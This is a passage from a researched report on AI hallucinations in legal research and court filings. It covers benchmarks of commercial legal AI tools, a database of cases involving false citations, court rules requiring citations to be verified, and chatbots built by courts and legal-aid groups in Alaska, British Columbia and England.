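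In a reply to the updated study, Dahn wrote for Thomson Reuters that the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests on real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study included types of questions that customers rarely ask.

Both sets of results could be right, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and did not claim to measure how often lawyers encounter errors in ordinary use. But Thomson Reuters did not publish its questions or answers with the 90% figure, so nobody outside the company can check it.

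### How a search can fail

Retrieval can fail at several points, and adding documents fixes only some of the failures. The simplest failure is that the collection does not contain the answer. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searched state statutes to find which states let unemployed people look only for part-time work. It could not find the rules for Utah, Oregon and Nevada, because those states set them in regulations or policy documents. Adding these documents to the collection would give the tool a chance to find the rules.

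The search may also miss a document that is in the collection, or rank a less useful one above it. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns people who commit a crime while mistaken about the facts. The tool relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a different concept with a similar name.

Legal research tools sometimes retrieve cases on the right subject from the wrong court. Lexis+ AI described a question about medical leave as unsettled in the Eleventh Circuit because it weighed older trial court rulings against a recent, binding decision by the circuit's appeals court. Adding more trial court rulings to the database could make this error more common, since it gives the search more close matches to return.

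Overruled law is harder to catch. Asked about abortion, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. It linked to a real case that no court had overruled, but that case described an older one that the Supreme Court had overruled, so checking the linked case's status would not have revealed the error. Statutes can mislead in the same way. Michigan's code still contains a formula for unemployment benefits that applies only to claims from before October 2000, and the tool that Afane and colleagues studied gave it as an answer.

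Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out cases that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, readers saw the overruled rule without the flag that could have warned them. Adding documents would help with such errors only where the collection lacks the overruling decision, and in these examples that decision was famous or easy to find.

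Finally, the model may have the right text and misread it. In one answer to the researchers, Westlaw's tool reversed the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States* that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has not thereby got back part of the money. In another answer, the tool confused what a company had announced about its online game with what the judge had decided. More data would not have prevented either error.

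Magesh and colleagues estimated how often each cause contributed to a hallucination. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one hallucinated response could have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search results | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

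These are informed guesses, because the researchers could see which documents a tool had retrieved but not which passages the model received. The guesses about Lexis+ AI also rest on fewer than 40 responses. Still, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw could in principle access every document they needed, so a lack of documents explains few of their errors.

*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that retrieval has changed the typical error from citing an invented case to citing a real document that is out of date or does not apply. The examples above fit this description. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) concludes that tests should check whether a source has the authority to support a claim, since a dissent or an agency's list of frequently asked questions lacks the authority of a binding statute.

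### Unemployment law in fifty states

Afane and colleagues tested newer versions of the commercial tools on a task that depends heavily on distinguishing between jurisdictions. Lawyers often need to know which states have a certain kind of law, and Westlaw and LexisNexis both sell AI tools that they say can survey all fifty states in minutes. The researchers asked the tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while they start a business. They took the answer key from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling.

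Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. The researchers calculated that answering yes to every question would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws in the government's survey, but half of its yes answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI made the opposite mistake and found only 29% of the laws.

Westlaw's mistakes were mostly misreadings. For example, the researchers asked which states may deduct a debt for overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefit. The tool wrongly named 20 states, often because it had found a law on deducting child support or recovering overpaid unemployment benefits instead. Westlaw was at a disadvantage because it limited questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation they gave Lexis+ AI.

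When the researchers repeated 24 questions in Lexis+ AI, asking about three states at a time instead of all fifty, half the answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. The database was presumably the same both times, so the fifty-state searches had missed laws that the tool was able to find.

STARA, a research tool that some of the same team had built, scored 83%. It divides each state's code into provisions and attaches the definitions and cross-references a reader would need. A language model then checks each provision that passes a keyword filter. This is slow, taking about 3.3 hours for one question across fifty states, or 50 minutes with four searches running at once.

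The government's lawyers had made mistakes too. Of 181 laws that STARA appeared to have reported wrongly, 135 were real laws missing from the official survey. Correcting the survey's answers raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The researchers did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, which favours their own tool. But when they checked three questions in detail, only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent errors were real laws, so a full correction would probably have raised Westlaw's score by only a few points.

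The comparison covers one area of law, and STARA used keyword filters designed for these questions. Still, the comparison is good evidence that how a tool prepares and searches statutes can matter more than how many it has, because all three tools searched laws that every state publishes.

### Three research tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers

Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, reported a more favourable result in *VLAIR*, published in October 2025. The study compared three legal research tools, a version of ChatGPT that could search the web, and practising lawyers on 200 questions about American law. Large law firms supplied the questions and model answers. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any resource except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each response without knowing who or what had written it.

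The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Accuracy made up 50% of this score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%. The legal tool from Alexi, the company in the licence dispute with Fastcase, scored 80% for accuracy against the lawyers' 71%, according to Vals AI's *Alexi* (2025).

ChatGPT also scored 80% for accuracy, even though it relied on the open web. The legal tools scored six points higher on average for their sources. But ChatGPT's sources were better on questions that needed the most recent information, perhaps because the legal tools often search only their own databases.

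The graders could give partial credit, and an answer could lose points by leaving something out, so these scores don't mean that the tools hallucinated 20% of the time. The lawyers may have lost points for omissions, since they tended to write short answers.

In about 800 responses, the products reported only 18 times that they could not find a source, eight times each for ChatGPT and Midpage and twice for Alexi. Missing documents may have caused other errors that the products did not report.

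Jurisdiction was a bigger problem. Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT did as well on these as on the others. The test was easier than ordinary research in one respect, because each question specified where to search, for example in federal case law. A tool that tends to pick the wrong state would have had less chance to do so.

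The companies also had some control over the results. Vals tested only products whose makers agreed, and it let the makers withdraw before publication. Neither Westlaw's nor Lexis's research tool is in the report. An earlier Vals study tested products from Thomson Reuters and vLex on tasks such as summarising documents, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Vals also discloses that at least one of the companies it tested is a customer. The blind grading makes favouritism in the scores less likely, but it can't correct for missing products.

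### Errors when the whole law is available

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) almost entirely avoided the problem of missing documents by studying 317 questions about two laws whose text was available to search, the GDPR in English and Luxembourg's civil code in French. They combined four language models with two kinds of search, one matching keywords and the other finding passages with a similar meaning. They divided each answer into separate claims and counted the answer as hallucinated if the evidence did not support every claim.

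Results ranged from 8% at best, for GPT-5 with keyword search on the Luxembourg code, to 48% at worst, for a small Llama model with meaning-based search on the GDPR. On the GDPR, switching from keyword to meaning-based search raised GPT-5's rate from 20% to 36%, but GPT-4 did better with meaning-based search. Developers therefore need to test a search method with the model they plan to use before choosing it.

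GPT-5 with keyword search had a lower rate on Luxembourg's code than on the GDPR, although far more people write about the GDPR. Supplying the text may have made up for what the model had not learned in training. However, its answers about the GDPR were more than twice as long, and the share of its claims that lacked support was nearly the same for both laws (1.2% and 1.5%). With keyword search, 18% of the small Llama model's claims about Luxembourg's code lacked support, compared with 5% of its claims about the GDPR. The French text may explain part of that difference.

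The study's exact rates may not be reliable. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the Luxembourg code, it reports that 17% of answers contained a claim that the evidence contradicted, but only 8% contained any unsupported claim. A contradicted claim should count as unsupported, so the two figures cannot both fit the study's definitions.

### False quotations from real cases

An American appeal in 2026 shows how these errors can reach a court. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug crimes and was challenging the longer sentence he had received for playing a leading role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload documents from the case to CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters's AI assistant, to produce a first draft of the brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious when they saw the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

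In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit identified three false quotations in the brief, one from the official commentary on sentencing and two from the court's own decisions in *United States v. Washington* and *United States v. Anthony*. All three sources were real. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in *Washington*, when it had upheld one. In *Anthony*, the court had ruled for the defendant on how to count participants, an issue unrelated to Farris's appeal. Farris's lawyer, Howe, accepted that the errors came from the AI draft and that he had failed to check it. The court replaced him and refused to pay him for the appeal.

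Missing data is a very unlikely explanation, because both decisions are published precedents of a federal appeals court and Westlaw has both. But the case does not prove that retrieval failed, because the opinion does not establish whether CoCounsel searched for the decisions, read them, or wrote about them from memory. A tool with access to Westlaw may still not consult it for a particular task, so lawyers using one need to see which documents it opened.

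### Connecting a chatbot to an open collection

People without a Westlaw or Lexis subscription can give a chatbot access to some of the same law through a connector, software that lets the chatbot search an outside collection and read the results. The Free Law Project offers a connector to CourtListener, and A2AJ offers one to its dataset of Canadian law. With the CourtListener connector, a tenant could ask for appeals court rulings on late rent in her state, and the chatbot could search for the opinions, open them and link to them in its answer. She could then read them herself for free.

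A2AJ's dataset leaves out decisions from some courts, so a chatbot that searches it to answer a Canadian tenant's question may find nothing, or it may find a ruling from another province that looks relevant. Neither project appears to have published a test of how much its connector improves a chatbot's answers.

CourtListener also has a citation lookup tool that finds the citations in a text and reports which cases, if any, match them. If a citation's volume and page belong to a different case, as in the "Grand Jury Subpoenas" example from Liu and colleagues, the user still has to compare the case names or have software do it.

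A citation that the tool can't find may still be real. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 citations are fabricated and that a database holds 99% of the real cases. The lookup will fail for all 100 fabricated citations and for 99 of the 9,900 real ones, so about half of the citations it can't find will be real. If the database holds only 90% of the real cases, the citations it can't find will include about ten real ones for every fabricated one. Someone who cited *Jones v. Gelb*, the prisoner's appeal missing from Westlaw and Lexis, might have been wrongly suspected of inventing it.

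A citation can be unreliable even if the tool finds it. A lookup would have found both *Washington* and *Anthony*, which the Farris brief cited. Software could also search each opinion for the quoted words, which would have exposed the two false quotations attributed to those cases. Checking the quotation from the sentencing commentary would have required searching a different collection. None of these checks would have revealed that the brief misstated what the court had decided.

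Language models can check whether a case supports a claim, but only imperfectly. As a possible safeguard, Demir tested cheap "decision models", which give a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. The best chatbot model's wrong citations fell by half when its choice of holding was accepted only if a decision model agreed. The most cautious decision model, Jev, still picked a holding in 30% of the questions where none of the options was right. It also rejected every option in 26% of the questions where the right holding was listed, so a lawyer who relied on it would have to look up many good citations by hand.

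## False citations in court filings

Lawyers and self-represented litigants sometimes file AI-written text without checking it, leaving judges to search for cases that don't exist. In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, noticed there was little data on these incidents and started a public database of court decisions about them. By November 23, 2026, it had 2,334 entries from dozens of countries, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

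### How the database grew

The database *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions that discuss AI use more than in passing and in which the judge finds, or at least implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin writes on the database's website that an opponent's accusation is normally not enough, but he has included some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved. Each decision counts once, however many invented cases it concerns. Many entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of punishments.

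The database had 116 decisions on May 25, 2025, when the programmer Willison (2025) described it on his blog. It had 712 by late December, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders updated after its release, gives a total of 1,345 for April 2026.

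The number of new decisions may now be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools.

This fall could shrink as Charlotin finds more decisions. The three quarters and the 117 decisions found so far for the fourth add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years. But the database had only 712 entries in late December 2025, so he must have found more than 200 of those earlier decisions since then. The third-quarter count will probably rise too, though perhaps not enough to match the first quarter's.

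Filings could also contain fewer invented cases and still be inaccurate. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a test in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside. A judge who finds the cited case in a database may not notice that it was set aside.

### Who files false citations

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries among the 2,184 listed in early October (68%). Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of these (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Most of the rest involved others, such as expert witnesses and judges.

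The share of cases with false citations that involve self-represented litigants seems to have changed little recently, although Liu and colleagues write that it has risen every year. A year before Vaquill's count, Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* found almost the same split, with 160 American cases involving self-represented litigants and 114 involving lawyers.

Pfefferkorn also looked up the lawyers' firms. Half were solo practices, and another 40% had two to 25 lawyers. Most American law firms are small, and Pfefferkorn did not compare these figures with the share of lawsuits such firms handle, so they do not show that lawyers in small firms are more careless. But small firms may have fewer people to check a brief and cheaper research subscriptions.

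By Vaquill's count, only 117 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers name the AI tool that produced the error. About half of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, but roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, such as the CoCounsel assistant in the Farris appeal.

The entries also record what was wrong with each filing. In an early version of Charlotin's list, 47 of 50 decisions dated January 9 to 23, 2026 involved invented material, nearly always a case. Seventeen involved a misrepresented source, ten a false quotation and two an overturned decision. Some involved several kinds of error. Invented cases are the easiest of these errors to detect, so the list probably understates how often AI misdescribes real law.

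### Why some courts look clean

A false citation enters the database only if someone notices it, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin or a contributor can find the decision. Unequal access to legal data affects every step. An opponent with a Westlaw subscription can spot an invented case more easily than a tenant without a lawyer can, and if a judge addresses the citation only in a spoken ruling, there is no written decision to find.

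Charlotin told Robert that his coverage of the United States is particularly strong because its court information is more accessible. In Germany, where courts publish perhaps 1% of their decisions, a local judge could reject a brief full of invented cases without anyone outside the courtroom learning of it. A low count from such a country is therefore weak evidence that its lawyers use AI carefully.

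Factors other than publication could also explain the differences between countries. Lawyers in common law countries cite more cases, which gives a model more chances to invent one. Charlotin also relies partly on referrals, and the database has had far more press coverage in some languages than others.

The same problem appears within the United States. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compares Charlotin's figures for early June with the number of decisions that Lexis and Westlaw had marked with a warning about unverified citations.

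| Source | Federal decisions | State decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

State courts hear most American cases but account for at most a third of these decisions. Some of the gap must come from the kinds of cases they handle, since a standard eviction form, for example, cites no precedents. But state trial judges also publish far fewer written rulings than federal ones. Charlotin counted more than twice as many state decisions as Westlaw did, so a researcher who used only Westlaw's warnings would have seen even less of the problem in state courts.

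### A count without a rate

Charlotin himself does not consider false citations a major problem. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. He may be right, but calculating how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations requires knowing how many such filings there are, and estimates vary widely.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints its researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California. The researchers also found that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. They calibrated their own estimate by comparing new complaints with filings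 from Charlotin's database and filings written before ChatGPT.

More people are also suing without lawyers. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share brought by plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% afterwards. In the two case categories that Cohen-Sasson studied more closely, complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more law than other complaints, but courts dismissed them more often (61% against 54%). AI may have weakened these complaints, or it may have helped people file weak claims that they would otherwise have dropped.

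If AI-assisted filings are growing this quickly, the fall in Charlotin's quarterly counts could mean that the error rate has dropped even faster. It could also mean that judges have grown used to false citations and mention them less. Only a check of a random sample of filings could show which explanation is right.

### From Mata to a murder appeal

*Mata v. Avianca* made the problem famous. In 2023 a passenger's lawyers in New York used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's motion to dismiss his injury claim. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the judge and the airline's lawyers questioned these decisions, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and filed what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the passenger's lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their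 firm.

Charlotin's database includes a few earlier incidents, from Brazil, Australia, England and Maine. Invented citations are also older than chatbots. Liu and colleagues found an American example from 2009.

According to Charlotin's summary, the lawyers in *Mata* said they had trouble finding federal precedents through their limited research subscription. The lawyers' own poor access to data therefore played a part. They could still have searched free websites for the supposed appeals court decisions, and finding none of them should have been a warning.

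In 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held a lawyer in contempt for an AI-written brief that contained invented witnesses and testimony, according to the public radio station KANW (2026). The lawyer was appealing a murder conviction. The brief also attributed made-up testimony to at least one person who did testify at the trial in Las Cruces, according to NetForLawyers, a company that trains lawyers. Statutes and judgments could not have supplied what a witness said at that trial, so the tool needed the transcript and the lawyer had to check the brief against it.

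### A South African tool and an English prosecutor

A South African case tests the idea that training on local law prevents such errors. In *Northbound Processing v. SA Diamond Regulator*, Northbound asked the High Court in Johannesburg to make the country's diamond and precious metals regulator release a refining licence. Acting Judge Smit (2025) gave judgment on June 30, 2025. While drafting it, he discovered that Northbound's lawyers had cited two cases that did not exist, according to Daily News (2025). The news site iAfrica reports at least four.

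The junior lawyer said he had used Legal Genius, a tool marketed as trained on South African law, and blamed time pressure. Northbound still got its licence, but the judge referred its legal team to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers, according to the law firm Michalsons.

The marketing does not show how much South African law the tool was trained on or whether it looked up cases before answering. Training only on local law would make a model less likely to cite an American case, but it could still invent South African ones if it answered without looking up cases.

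In another South African case, two court researchers looked for nine cited cases and could find only two, one of which had the wrong citation, according to the law firm Werksmans. The judge had already searched two series of law reports and SAFLII, a free website for South African judgments. Without such a website, these checks would take longer and courts might skip them.

People can also cite an invented case without opening a chatbot. In 2026 an English crown prosecutor cited one to the High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a blog post, quotes the Guardian, which understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". Most people who had made such errors in British courts that year had no legal qualifications, and many of their cases were in employment tribunals.

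### Invented cases inside legal databases

A judge who punishes someone for citing an invented case usually has to name the case, which puts its name in a real court decision. In *Mata*, Judge Castel also attached a copy of one of the opinions ChatGPT invented, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, watermarked with a warning not to cite it as legal authority.

Westlaw and Lexis both imported the full text of the invented opinion at first, according to the UNC Law Library. They also turned its citations into links, some of which led to other invented cases. Within days, they added disclaimers and replaced the text with an image, so readers could still view the opinion but a text search would no longer find it.

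Both companies now put a warning at the top of decisions that discuss false citations, and they try not to link those citations to anything. Avoiding these links is difficult because an invented case name may come with a real volume and page number, and both databases have sometimes linked such citations to the unrelated case printed there. In June 2026, Lexis was planning to let readers jump to the first suspect citation and see what was wrong with it.

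The precautions seem to have worked for *Varghese*. By June 2026 other courts had cited *Mata* more than 250 times, but only one had cited *Varghese*, and that one used it as an example of the danger. But *Varghese* is an unusually famous fake, and judges would probably recognise it without a warning.

These warnings are editorial material, so a developer who downloads the same decisions from a court's website won't get them. The judge's own words usually make clear that the case is invented, but a search tool may split a decision into short passages and retrieve one that quotes the false citation without the judge's explanation. A model trained on many discussions of *Varghese* might learn the case's name better than the fact that it doesn't exist. Developers could reduce both risks by marking invented citations in their data and keeping them out of any index of real cases.

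The danger is greater when a judge unknowingly relies on an invented case, because the case then appears as law in a genuine court decision. Someone who later checks the citation would find that decision, which would seem to confirm it. The April 2026 figures in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* include incidents involving 16 judges.

Research databases can also introduce errors. According to Charlotin's summary of *Gharavi v. Google*, someone filed a statement citing a nonexistent Wisconsin criminal case that Bloomberg Law had reported. The court decided that relying on Bloomberg was an honest mistake and refused to punish it. It is unclear from the summary how the citation got into Bloomberg Law.

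### Penalties, disclosure and verification

Courts mostly respond after false citations have caused harm, and the penalties vary widely. Of the 50 decisions from January 2026, 21 ended in a warning, sometimes with a further order. In the cases involving American lawyers where Vaquill found a dollar amount, the median was $3,000 and the highest was $110,204, though these amounts include opponents' legal fees as well as fines. Courts have also suspended lawyers. The Ninth Circuit barred the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* from practising before it for six months and fined each of them $2,500.

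Honesty about false citations can reduce a lawyer's penalty. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and found that the seriousness of the error set the baseline penalty, while delay, concealment and blaming others often affected the outcome. But judges on the same court can disagree. In a bankruptcy case, the Seventh Circuit's majority responded to a brief full of false citations by only reminding the lawyer to be careful, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions (UIC Law Library, *Oozing Into the Courts*).

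Some judges try to prevent errors by requiring people to disclose that they used AI. American judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI, ranging from disclosure requirements to bans, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*. Judges can use disclosures to decide which filings need a closer look, but disclosure does not make anyone check a citation. It will also become less useful as a warning as more filings are drafted with AI. Someone who copies a case from a search engine's AI summary may not realise there is anything to disclose.

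A duty to verify citations avoids these problems because it applies no matter how the citation was found. The UNC Law Library reports that in late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require verification in filings that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Texas has proposed requiring people who sign filings to vouch for their citations, quotations and holdings, according to Demir. California's state bar has proposed a similar duty for lawyers. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate about AI use but decided against it.

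American lawyers already had a duty to check what they sign, so the new rules mainly make that duty more explicit. The rules may matter more to people without lawyers, who are less likely to know that a chatbot can invent a case. In New York, the duties that come with signing a filing apply to everyone. If a judge adopts the state's model AI rule, a self-represented litigant who uses AI must review and certify the filing as a lawyer would, according to *From Process to Evidence*.

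### Checking a citation without Westlaw

Suppose a Florida tenant asks a chatbot to help with a motion, and the chatbot cites six cases. She can paste the citations, one at a time, into CourtListener's free lookup tool. If the tool opens a case with the right name, she can read the opinion to see whether it supports her argument.

If CourtListener's lookup doesn't find a citation the tenant is checking, the citation may still be correct. Liu and colleagues tested AI citation checkers on excerpts from briefs written before 2022, some with planted errors. The excerpts included 132 correct citations that the lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of these as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 did better because it also searched elsewhere, and the tenant could do the same by looking for the case name on the court's own website.

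She may not be able to confirm the page number, because the page breaks of many printed law reports are available only on Westlaw and Lexis. About a fifth of the opinions that the AI checkers retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. She also has no free and complete way to check whether a later court has overruled the case. Commercial services provide this information, and the Free Law Project is still building a free alternative.

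An AI checker could save her time, but it would miss some errors and raise false alarms. In the same test, GPT-5 caught 84% of the planted errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors. If she can't tell which warnings are correct, she might delete citations that would have helped her.

A tenant is safest citing only cases that she has opened and read. If she can get to a public law library, many offer free access to Westlaw or Lexis, which would help her read cases she can't open elsewhere. Otherwise she may have to leave out a real decision that her landlord's lawyer could easily find and cite.

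Courts could make the Florida rule fairer by accepting an honest statement such as "I could not find a copy of this case". They could also require anyone who cites an unpublished decision to attach a copy. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes this proposal, which Shay Elbaum made. The requirement would help an opponent without a subscription, but it would not have stopped the lawyers in *Mata*, who filed copies of cases that did not exist.

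Checking that a case exists is easier in Canada. Liu and colleagues cite an Ontario tribunal that said this took only "a simple search on CanLII". CanLII bans bulk downloading, but a litigant can still look up six cases.

### Do the rules reduce errors?

The evidence that penalties deter false citations is weak so far. Cases increased rapidly in 2025, two years after the well-publicised penalty in *Mata*, and Pfefferkorn points out that they continued despite court orders and training courses. Even a personal warning can fail. According to Scientific American, in April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court punished a lawyer who had promised to stop citing invented cases, then cited more in the next sentence. But AI use was growing throughout this period, and there might have been even more cases without the penalties.

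The apparent fall in 2026 is just as hard to interpret. Florida's rule took effect too late to explain the drop from the first quarter to the second, and models were improving at the same time. Charlotin's database cannot separate the effect of court rules from that of better models, and a new rule might raise his count at first by prompting judges to check more citations.

A better test would check every citation in random samples of filings made before and after May 2026, in Florida and in similar states without such a rule. If false citations fell more in Florida, the rule would be a likely reason. Researchers would need to count filings by lawyers and by self-represented litigants separately, because a rule that works for people with Westlaw might only discourage people without it from citing cases.

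The main obstacle is getting the filings, especially from state courts. According to Hicks, CourtListener will soon add case records and filings from courts in five states.

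## Assistants built for courts and legal aid

People without a lawyer often need the right form and a deadline more than a precedent. Courts and advice charities publish this information on their websites, and some have built assistants that answer only from those pages. The operator owns the text, so it needs no publisher's licence. Each assistant covers one place, so users don't risk getting an answer based on another country's law, and the collection is small enough for staff to check. The published tests of these assistants are small and measure different things.

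### Probate in Alaska

Alaska's courts released the Alaska Virtual Assistant, or AVA, in January 2026, according to *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026). AVA answers questions about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. A user might ask which form transfers the title of a late relative's car.

AVA draws its answers from the court system's self-help pages and links to the pages it used. It does not cover other kinds of cases or other states' laws, according to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*. It also can't review a document or tell people what to do in their case. The court directs people with other legal problems to the rest of its self-help website.

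LawDroid, a legal AI company founded by the lawyer Tom Martin, built the software. The National Center for State Courts, which advises American courts, provided the first grant. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) describes how hard it was to keep the model within its collection. When testers asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of an Alaska law school, but the state has none. Aubrie Souza, a consultant on the project, said such errors occurred regardless of the model. The model was supposed to use only its collection, so adding more probate documents would not have prevented this error.

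The team wrote 91 test questions, checked each answer by hand and had LawDroid correct the problems they found. This took so long that they cut the list to 16 questions, according to NBC News, or 15, according to Court Leader's Advantage. The shorter list mixed complicated questions, common ones and some that AVA had got wrong.

A short list of test questions can show whether a new model has brought back an old mistake, but it can easily miss rare mistakes. An assistant that gets 5% of questions wrong has a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) of passing 16 randomly chosen questions, and about a 1% chance of passing 91. The court system does not appear to have published AVA's score on either list.

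AVA costs very little to run. Martin told NBC News that 20 questions cost about 11 cents in one set-up, so 10,000 would cost $55. Staff time was the larger expense, because a project planned for three months took more than fifteen. Stacey Marz, who runs the court system's administration, had hoped AVA could do the work of Alaska's family law helpline staff, but she gave up that aim because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete.

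AVA answers at any hour, and no one checks its answers first. The court keeps transcripts and may ask an outside organisation to audit them and publish a report. An audit would be better evidence than either list of questions because it would cover what people actually asked.

### Forty-two hard questions in British Columbia

The People's Law School, a nonprofit that teaches the public about law in British Columbia, has published much more about its tests. Its chatbot, Beagle+, draws on the organisation's two websites, one of which covers more than 190 topics. Staff write the pages and volunteer lawyers check them, according to the People's Law School's *Beagle+*. The Law Foundation of British Columbia helps pay for it. Beagle+ launched in February 2024 and now runs on ChatGPT-5.4.

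The People's Law School's *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025) describes a late-2023 test of seven chatbot set-ups on 42 difficult questions from real people. Three lawyers judged every answer. They counted an answer as "safe" if it was accurate on points that affected someone's rights or next steps, so getting an agency's name wrong did not make it unsafe. They separately rated how much the answer would help the person.

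| Set-up | Safe | Unsafe | Very unsafe | Very valuable | Valuable | Not valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first instructions | 35 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 11 |
| GPT-4, first instructions | 37 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5, second instructions | 35 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 33 | 8 |
| GPT-4, second instructions | 41 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 31 | 10 |
| The same, with less random wording | 39 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 26 | 13 |
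| GPT-4, third instructions | 40 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 26 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, third instructions | 41 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 14 | 3 |

The safety and value ratings need to be read together, because a chatbot that declined every question would be safe but have no value. GPT-4 with the second set of instructions gave 41 safe answers, but ten of its answers had no value. With the third set, which required links to sources and a grade 8 reading level, the number of very valuable answers rose from one to ten. Switching to GPT-4 Turbo raised it to 25. The team made these gains within about two weeks, presumably using much the same web pages, so most of the improvement came from better instructions and a better model.

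Seventeen of the 42 questions had no answer on the websites. The best set-ups still gave only one unsafe answer each, so missing pages did not usually lead them to give dangerous advice. But the totals don't separate these 17 questions from the others, and a safe answer to one of them may have done little more than refer the person elsewhere.

One unsafe answer in 42 is an error rate of 2.4%. With so few questions, the true rate on similar ones could be as high as about 13%. The team also used the same questions to choose its instructions, which tends to make the score higher than it would be on new questions. However, the questions were harder than those most people ask.

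The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* gives different accuracy figures of 70% with GPT-3.5, 90% with GPT-4 and 99% after further work. These can't be the safety scores from the published test, because GPT-3.5 scored 83% there and a score of 99% was impossible, as one mistake in 42 lowers the score to 98%. They may come from another test or a rough estimate.

The same account describes an early error in which the chatbot agreed that private car sales are always final, as many people in British Columbia wrongly believe. A buyer who already believed this might well have rated the answer helpful. Citizen Portal, in a summary of a panel discussion, reports that 82% of people who rated Beagle+ found it helpful, rising to about 90% after the change to a newer model. By then it had handled more than 15,000 conversations. Staff spent the equivalent of two days a week reviewing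 flagged conversations, after users had received the answers.

### A supervisor checks the answer in Greater Manchester

Caddy is a tool for advisers at Citizens Advice, a network of charities that gives free advice in England and Wales. The public never uses it directly. Citizens Advice offices in Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford developed it with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a British government team. An adviser types in a question while helping a client, and Caddy searches the government's website and Citizens Advice's own guidance and drafts a reply. A supervisor then edits, approves or rejects the draft, according to Stanford Law School.

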